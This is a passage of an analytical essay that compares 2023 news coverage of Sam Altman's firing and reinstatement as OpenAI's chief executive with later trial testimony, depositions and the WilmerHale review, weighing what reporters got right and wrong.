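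That is strong evidence that Microsoft and Altman were in a good position by Monday, but it doesn't show that money settled the matter. "Always" is far too strong, because the investors had lost on Sunday night. The directors gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Many of the staff were waiting for the tender offer, so they could be counted as part of "money", but then the word covers almost everyone who wanted Altman back and the claim explains less.

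The Christian Science Monitor's *What turmoil over a CEO tells us about the future of AI* (2023), published the same day, was more cautious. Its writer thought the outcome "may signal" a powerful role for capitalists and that techno-optimism had won out "at OpenAI", limiting the claim to one company. The writer also reported that the board had come to feel it couldn't trust Altman, a reason most of the columnists left out. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, called the affair an "early skirmish". Lilly Irani, a professor of communication, said "Money wins a lot", which resembles Warzel's title, but she was arguing that optimists and doomers both missed the question of who gets to decide how AI is designed and used.

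*Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023), the opening of a Wired article reposted by the computer-security site HITB, recalls that Altman had toured the world in 2023 presenting OpenAI's structure as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he had told Bloomberg in June. Toby Ord, the philosopher who had defended the directors that weekend, replied, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

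This version of "caution lost" stands up best because it doesn't depend on why the directors acted. Whether they fired Altman over safety, honesty or a quarrel about board seats, the test of the safeguard was the same. Ord's wording is slightly too strong, since the directors did fire him and could have kept him out if they had been willing to risk losing the company. But a power they could use only by wrecking what they were supposed to look after was much weaker than the one Altman had advertised.

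The angriest column was Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* (2023). It mentions Microsoft's observer seat on the board, which OpenAI announced on 29 November, so it probably came out at least a week after Altman's return. The writer argued that "a nonprofit was defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and called the result a "resounding victory" for effective accelerationists, who want to build technology as fast as possible.

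The column contradicts itself. The writer names D'Angelo as a returning member, then says that OpenAI had to "oust its entire board". The writer also admits that nobody really knows why the board fired Altman, then says it was a conflict between the for-profit and nonprofit sides. "Conspiracy" suggests secret planning, but investors had been telling reporters since Saturday what they wanted. The underlying complaint is reasonable, though. Investors with no vote had helped to undo a charity's decision, and the column said so more plainly than the admiring business reports had.

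The columnists agreed on who had won, but they didn't all approve. Scientific American's writer was appalled and Roose sounded wry, while people in Silicon Valley were celebrating a win for the "good guys".

### Terms that cut the other way

Under Tuesday's compromise, Altman would report to a board on which he had no vote. D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, would help choose further directors and oversee the inquiry into Altman's conduct.

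A New York Times reconstruction published in December made the deal look more like a negotiation. D'Angelo had suggested Larry Summers, and after Summers joined the talks, Altman dropped his demand for a board seat and accepted the inquiry. The staff letter had named Bret Taylor as an acceptable director, but the old board wanted him too. The old board had therefore helped choose the new directors.

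Wednesday's columnists had also judged the agreement before its details were settled. Altman was officially reinstated a week later, as Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

The Columbia Journalism Review said on 30 November that Altman's return was "not an all-out victory", because he and Brockman had lost their board seats and the new board would investigate. The writer also wondered whether customers would trust OpenAI after so much upheaval. But he called the accelerationists' apparent victory "obvious", citing the technology analyst Benedict Evans's remark that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it".

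The review expressed doubt that Altman had won everything, but little doubt that caution had lost. That seems the wrong way round. Altman's return to his job was a matter of record, while the claim that caution had lost depended on a motive for the firing that Shear had denied on 20 November and Toner on 29 November, the day before the article appeared.

The review and Evans also undercounted the board members who ousted Altman. The review wrote that "the three board members who ousted him" were gone, and Evans wrote of a "half-baked coup by three people". Both left out the fourth, D'Angelo, which makes the board's defeat look total. The review introduced him as a member of the new board without mentioning that he had sat on the old one.

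### A verdict that could make itself true

In December, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wrote that mainstream stories shared an inaccurate account, in which Altman had won and this proved that the tech elite and big money were in charge. He thought the tech elite and its critics in the press both wanted this to be true and were helping to make it true by repeating it, because "often power resides where people believe it resides".

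A board's power over a chief executive depends partly on what people expect to happen if the directors use it. If employees, investors and future directors have all read that nobody can fire Altman, directors will hesitate to try and staff will side with him sooner, so the belief will turn out to be correct even if the bylaws stay the same. Roose's statement that cautious directors would no longer have a veto is the sort of sentence Mowshowitz had in mind, because it describes a shift in expectations as if it were a change in the rules.

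Mowshowitz had some evidence for his reading of the deal. He saw the new board as D'Angelo and two fairly neutral arbiters. In December the Times quoted a text in which Altman told Ron Conway, who wanted Altman's name cleared, that the directors "really want silence". The text suggests that Altman did not fully control his board. Mowshowitz praised TIME as the first mainstream outlet to treat the outcome as unclear, because its profile of Altman said he might have either more or less power in his second stint.

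He sympathised with the directors. He wrote that he had talked to a Times reporter to help explain the affair, and that he knew at least one of the December article's writers had read his posts. His complaint that the newspaper had kept the wrong framing was partly that it had not adopted his own.

He also gave no example of anyone who acted differently because of a column. The obvious alternative is that the press described power Altman already had. The staff revolt came before any of Wednesday's verdicts, and future directors would have learned the same lesson from it if nobody had written about capitalism or leviathans. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024, after the inquiry ended, which would be expected whether the coverage had strengthened him or the columnists had judged the balance of power correctly.

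Mowshowitz's narrower point is stronger. On 22 November nobody knew how the new board would treat Altman, and many writers announced the answer anyway.

By 8 December, *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023), a New York Times morning newsletter that News Sniffer also archived, described the affair as a "boardroom coup" that had pushed out a "charismatic leader". When Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and returned 11 days later, in November 2026, Constantz's *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback compares to return of Jobs, Altman* listed Altman among the leaders whom boards had brought back, and La Nación's *El regreso de Jensen Huang como jefe de Nvidia* called Huang's return a déjà vu. Constantz gave a lack of candour as the OpenAI board's reason for firing Altman and did not mention a fight over AI safety.

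## Later testimony and investigations compared with the coverage

In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. The witnesses included Altman, Murati, Nadella and three of the four directors who had removed Altman. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. Competition claims were still pending in August, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary.

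### What the witnesses stood to gain

Testimony is the strongest of the later evidence, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. The documents shown in court are more reliable in one way, because the people who wrote them in 2023 did not know that a jury would read them. But Musk's lawyers chose many of those documents. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site whose reporters reviewed more than 200 of them, warned that they were a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

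All the witnesses also had something at stake.

| Witness | Role in 2023 | Interest when testifying |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | Voted to fire Altman | Owns a stake in OpenAI, thinks OpenAI is probably paying his lawyers, and co-founded a competing lab |
| Murati | Chief technology officer, then interim chief executive | Runs a rival start-up and has her own part in the firing to explain |
| Toner and McCauley | Voted to fire Altman | Defending a decision that cost them their seats |
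| Altman | Fired and reinstated | A defendant whom Musk wanted removed, at a company preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Nadella | Offered Altman a job | Microsoft was also a defendant |
| Shivon Zilis | Former director | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |

Sutskever's evidence against Altman carries the most weight because his stake in OpenAI gives him a reason to protect the company. He gave a long deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in October 2025, and much of it is available online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

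The next best source is the review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a committee of OpenAI's new board hired in December 2023. The firm interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper that summarised an investigation by The New Yorker, the lawyers reported their findings orally and nobody published a written report. The public has only the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, on the day it announced that Altman was rejoining the board. The passages in it that favour the old directors are the most believable, because OpenAI had no reason to invent them.

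Toner gave her first long public account on a TED podcast in May 2024. She had already lost her board seat, so she had less to protect than a serving director, but she was still justifying her own vote. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* followed in May 2025. Both books reconstruct the firing from interviews, many with unnamed sources.

Lawyers asked Sutskever about two sentences in an article that Hagey had published in The Wall Street Journal ahead of the book. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman to be replaced, but denied expecting employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He had not spoken to Hagey. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but they suggest that even patient reporting, published sixteen months after the events, can be partly wrong about what a person was thinking.

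Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026, after interviewing more than a hundred people and obtaining internal memos. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) attributed the memos to Sutskever and to Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The memos are strong evidence of what insiders were complaining about before the firing, although neither man wrote them under oath and both now run competitors.

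### The cause: lying, and a safety review

During the five days, most reporters explained the firing as a fight between safety and speed. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, and ruled out worries about safety, money or how fast OpenAI was moving.

WilmerHale also concluded that the board statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". If that is right, the directors had already given their real reason in the sentence about candour, and reporters spent five days looking for another one behind it.

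The evidence behind the firing came out later. Before the firing, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of a pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. The New Yorker described about 70 pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, possibly because it counted both memos. Sutskever sent the Altman memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing him.

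Toner similarly testified that there was "no one single cause" for the firing but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The directors also wrote to staff on the Sunday between his firing and reinstatement that no single incident had caused the firing.

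The safety storyline had some basis, though, because one of the alleged lies was about a safety review. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that examines models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo seems to cover the same episode in a section about GPT-4 Turbo. Altman presented that model at the developer conference on 6 November, where, according to Swisher's sources, he had gone too far, too fast.

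A director who heard this story could have objected to the risk, the lie, or both. Sutskever linked the two at trial, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, Reuters reported. Toner had also said on the podcast that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Outlets therefore seem to have oversimplified the safety storyline. The directors thought Altman had misled them about safety, among other subjects, but nothing in the later evidence shows that they fired him to slow down AI.

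Later testimony made the two small grievances that employees found unconvincing on the Monday, about a duplicated project and conflicting remarks to directors, more credible. In his deposition, Sutskever said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Murati's main concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The two anecdotes were probably examples from a long list, the rest of which staff had not heard.

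Reporters missed at least one complaint that would have made the charge of poor candour easier to understand. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing, while Toner said she was used to not knowing much. Zilis, who had served with them, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern". Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

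### Altman's replies

According to GeekWire, Altman responded that the ChatGPT launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been talking for months about building a chat product. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about the release. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he hid a project, but a weak one against the charge that he kept the board poorly informed.

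Altman briefly disputed the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." In March 2024, when OpenAI published the review's findings, he had admitted only that he should have handled a disagreement with a director "with more grace and care", as quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators about "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

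Toner had said that Altman misled the board. Bret Taylor, the new chair, responded in a statement to the podcast, citing WilmerHale's finding that concerns about safety, the pace of development and finances had not caused the firing. Toner had not claimed that they did. OpenAI's summary also lists statements to investors, customers and business partners among the things that did not cause the firing, but it does not list statements to directors.

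WilmerHale found that the directors were free to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", so they were also free to keep him. This was not a finding that he had been honest. O'Brien and Hadero, reporting for AP, were careful to attribute the finding to OpenAI and to quote Taylor telling reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith".

People still dispute whether Altman lied, partly because the directors checked so little. Sutskever admitted he had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo, and said doing so "didn't occur to me". He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but he had heard this from Murati. She said Brad Lightcap, the author of Saturday's memo to staff, had told her.

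The claim that Altman was fired from Y Combinator may still be true, although he and Paul Graham both publicly deny it. The New Yorker reported that Graham had told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". In November 2023, unnamed sources had given The Washington Post a similar account of Altman's departure.

### The plotters: Sutskever and the people who helped him

Coverage during the five days portrayed Sutskever as the ringleader and Murati as a bystander who inherited Altman's job. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote on the Monday that she "took the reins when cofounder Ilya Sutskever and the OpenAI board booted" Altman. Two days later, Fortune listed the "coup plotters" as Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, omitting D'Angelo and Murati.

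Some of the later evidence supports the reporters who called Sutskever a mastermind. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true after several directors left. When he wrote the memo, he thought the appropriate action was "termination". The Times' report that the board had been shrinking and quarrelling over its empty seats was therefore more important than it looked on the Tuesday, when most readers probably noticed the argument over Toner's paper instead.

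Sutskever wrote the memo at the other directors' request. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, asking whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Asked why he had not checked some of her claims, Sutskever said, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." At trial, he said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

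Reporters missed Murati's part in the firing during the five days. The New York Times reported some of it in March 2024, and her lawyer then denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired. Murati testified that Altman was deceptive at times but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive. She called the company under him "a very difficult and chaotic environment to work" in, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider.

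Those positions are compatible, since an executive can give directors a thick file of complaints hoping they will make her boss behave better. Sutskever's phrase about long discussions does not show what Murati argued for in them. Toner was less forgiving in her deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. She said Murati was checking which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind", and that Murati had not wanted to tell her team how much her conversations had influenced the board. Murati's intentions are still in dispute, but there is little doubt that she supplied evidence.

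She also kept talking to Altman after the firing. In one exchange shown to the jury, he asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Profile writers who introduced her that weekend as the board's capable choice could not have known that she had helped make the board's case and was keeping Altman informed.

Sutskever's later testimony suggests another reason for his change of sides, which journalists had presented as remorse, mentioning a plea from Brockman's wife. He testified that on the Saturday or Sunday Toner told the directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He joined a call with Amodei and others from Anthropic and was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled the other directors being "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised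 practical obstacles. So by Monday he disagreed with his fellow directors about what should happen to the company. He may have felt remorse too, but he did not withdraw what he had written about Altman, and in 2025 he confirmed that it had been his view.

Writers still described the firing as a plot after the review had found that the board acted within its powers. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) called Toner "one of the ringleaders" of an "ultimately unsuccessful coup" and D'Angelo the only one left of "the original four plotters". The article did include D'Angelo, whose importance hardly any reporter conveyed in 2023. He had voted for the firing, had probably asked for the memo behind it, and then led the talks on Altman's return.

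### The staff: a real revolt with mixed motives

Murati's testimony largely confirms reports that the staff revolt threatened the company's existence. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. Both were explaining why they had changed their positions, so they had some reason to overstate the danger.

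A private email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, is better evidence because he sent it on the Sunday morning, before the staff letter existed. He described "a whole horde of researchers" contacting Altman and Brockman on the Friday to express loyalty and say they would resign. The anger therefore came before Microsoft's job offer and before anyone was collecting signatures. Later accounts that staff were pressured to sign, or that the threat was a bluff, are believable for the last hundred or so names, but they don't explain why researchers were already saying on the Friday that they would resign.

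Motives for signing the employee letter were more mixed than general news reports suggested. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023), like other such reports, noted that Sutskever and Murati had both signed. This gave readers a strong impression that Sutskever no longer supported the firing he had instigated and that Murati never had. The letter called the directors unfit to oversee the company, but Sutskever and Murati, two of its most prominent signatories, had provided the evidence on which the directors acted. The signatures were evidence that employees wanted the company to survive, but not that they trusted Altman.

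Reporters described the size of the employee revolt accurately but oversimplified the reasons for it. Nadella's deposition revealed an estimate that was not public in 2023: Microsoft expected to spend about $25 billion to take on OpenAI's team, matching their pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million for each of 770 people, though the real division would have been very uneven. Nobody has shown how much the employees knew, but if they had any idea that Microsoft was planning on this scale, their threat to leave was more credible than the directors apparently thought on the Monday night.

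### What Altman's side told reporters

Unlike the directors, who had almost no such help, Altman had friends who were used to dealing with the press, including Ron Conway, the investors who talked of suing, and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky, who advised him over the weekend. None of this was secret, and most of it looks like ordinary lobbying by people who thought their friend had been wronged. Less is known about which of them spoke to which reporters off the record, so it is hard to say how much of the anonymous sourcing came from one organised effort.

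Scott's email shows how Microsoft prepared its version of events. He sent it to Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, and copied in Nadella and other executives. The time was 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, according to *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes messages from court records. Scott began by offering to help Shaw "with the timeline and with our best understanding of what was going on".

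The full text is in *Why Sam Altman was fired*, from the trade site Indian Television. Scott gave two causes. The first was that OpenAI's researchers resented losing staff and computer chips to the teams that built products. The second was that Sutskever had taken it badly when Altman promoted Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever and had made the breakthroughs Sutskever was looking for. Scott thought the board had been "highly susceptible" to Sutskever's complaints because two directors were effective altruists and no one on the board had enough experience of running things.

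Scott was explaining the dismissal to the man who would have to answer reporters' questions about it, but his email does not mention a lack of candour, the only reason the board had given. He wrote that Murati sounded "like she had been run over by a truck" when she phoned him with the news, so he evidently did not know that she had been supplying screenshots. Any reporter briefed from this email would have heard about jealousy, chips and naive directors, but nothing about whether Altman had told the board the truth.

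No evidence has come out that Shaw passed the account on, but its themes appeared in print that weekend. Metz's sources mentioned Sutskever's diminished role, and The Washington Post described Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism on Saturday, before Scott wrote. Scott may have been repeating what reporters already had, or he and the reporters may all have been hearing it from people around Altman.

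Scott's account may still be true. Sutskever's memo also covered the Pachocki episode, but as a case of Altman lying to both men. Sutskever could have had both hurt pride and a justified complaint, so the importance of the promotion is still disputed. Scott's email is evidence of how Microsoft understood the firing on the second morning. When the email became public in 2026, Indian Television called it "the clearest account yet" and wrote that the fight was about "who got the GPUs". Internal Tech Emails ran it under a heading about why the board "really" fired Altman. More than two years after the events, outlets were again presenting one interested party's theory as the hidden truth. Windows Central reported that Nadella testified he had never had a clear explanation from the board.

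### Microsoft's part in the settlement

In 2023, writers praised Nadella's late-night hiring of Altman as an improvised masterstroke. Court documents show more preparation and less enthusiasm than that coverage suggested. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. on the Saturday that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, more than a day before the announcement, Microsoft president Brad Smith had the paperwork ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. As a defendant he had a reason to sound reluctant, but the cost estimate makes him easy to believe. The coverage rightly described the offer as clever but oversimplified it by treating it as a prize.

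More importantly, reporters missed that on the Tuesday, while OpenAI's directors were negotiating over who would replace them, Altman was asking Microsoft's executives which candidates they would accept. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. The court has redacted the names, so nobody outside the talks can say whether either person would otherwise have joined the board.

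GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto". That is a little too strong, because Smith also objected to Larry Summers, whom he found "so mercurial", and Summers still got the seat. Altman told them he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" The exchange supports both main readings of the settlement. Altman had to take a director his allies distrusted, and an investor with no board seat was helping to screen a charity's directors. Columnists who wrote that Wednesday that money had won were closer to the truth than their published evidence could show.

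### Smaller claims

Several other reports from November 2023 can now be set beside what witnesses and documents have added.

| Claim in the coverage | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and others discussed removing Toner (The New York Times) | Sutskever discussed it with Altman and at least once supported it | Correct |
| Toner said OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission (The New York Times, and more strongly the staff letter) | Sutskever, who attended the meeting, recalled her putting it even more directly | Correct, and the letter's wording may be closer |
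| The board explored a merger with Anthropic (The Information) | Sutskever described the call, but did not know which side had proposed it | Correct, with the origin disputed |
| The directors bungled the firing (MacLellan and many others) | WilmerHale found no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond, and Sutskever called the process "rushed" | Correct |
| Microsoft had one minute's notice (Axios) | Scott wrote that Murati phoned him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman | Still disputed |

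If Kevin Scott's email was right about the phone call, Microsoft knew about 40 minutes before the public did. But Satya Nadella testified that someone pulled him out of a meeting and told him after the fact. Scott wrote the email two days after the events and Nadella testified more than two years later, so the email is probably more reliable. The reported figure of one minute's notice made Microsoft look more wronged.

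### Errors reporters could have avoided

Reporters had almost no chance of getting the memo. Sutskever had sent it, in a form designed to disappear, to three people who had cited legal risk as their reason for saying nothing. The directors may also have been protecting Murati, since showing anyone the screenshots would have exposed her as the main source. Meanwhile, she was pressing them for a fuller justification, which made it look to outsiders as if they had none. Reporters were just as unlikely to get Microsoft's texts and cost estimates.

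Reporters could also have found other facts at the time. Axios had reported that Murati knew on the Thursday night that she was taking over, so profile writers could have asked what she had told the board and why she had accepted. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and Zilis, a former director, knew the board was angry about ChatGPT. The former directors might all have refused to talk, but a reporter looking for examples of poor candour would have done well to call them before calling another investor.

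The clearest avoidable mistake in the coverage was treating the board's silence as evidence that it had no case. Reporters could have written that the directors had accused Altman of misleading them and would not say how, without taking the directors' side. Even with Sutskever's 52-page memo, a careful newsroom would have found mostly second-hand complaints and would have had to make the phone calls to check them that the directors had not made. Sutskever had named people in the memo whom he thought the board might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them.
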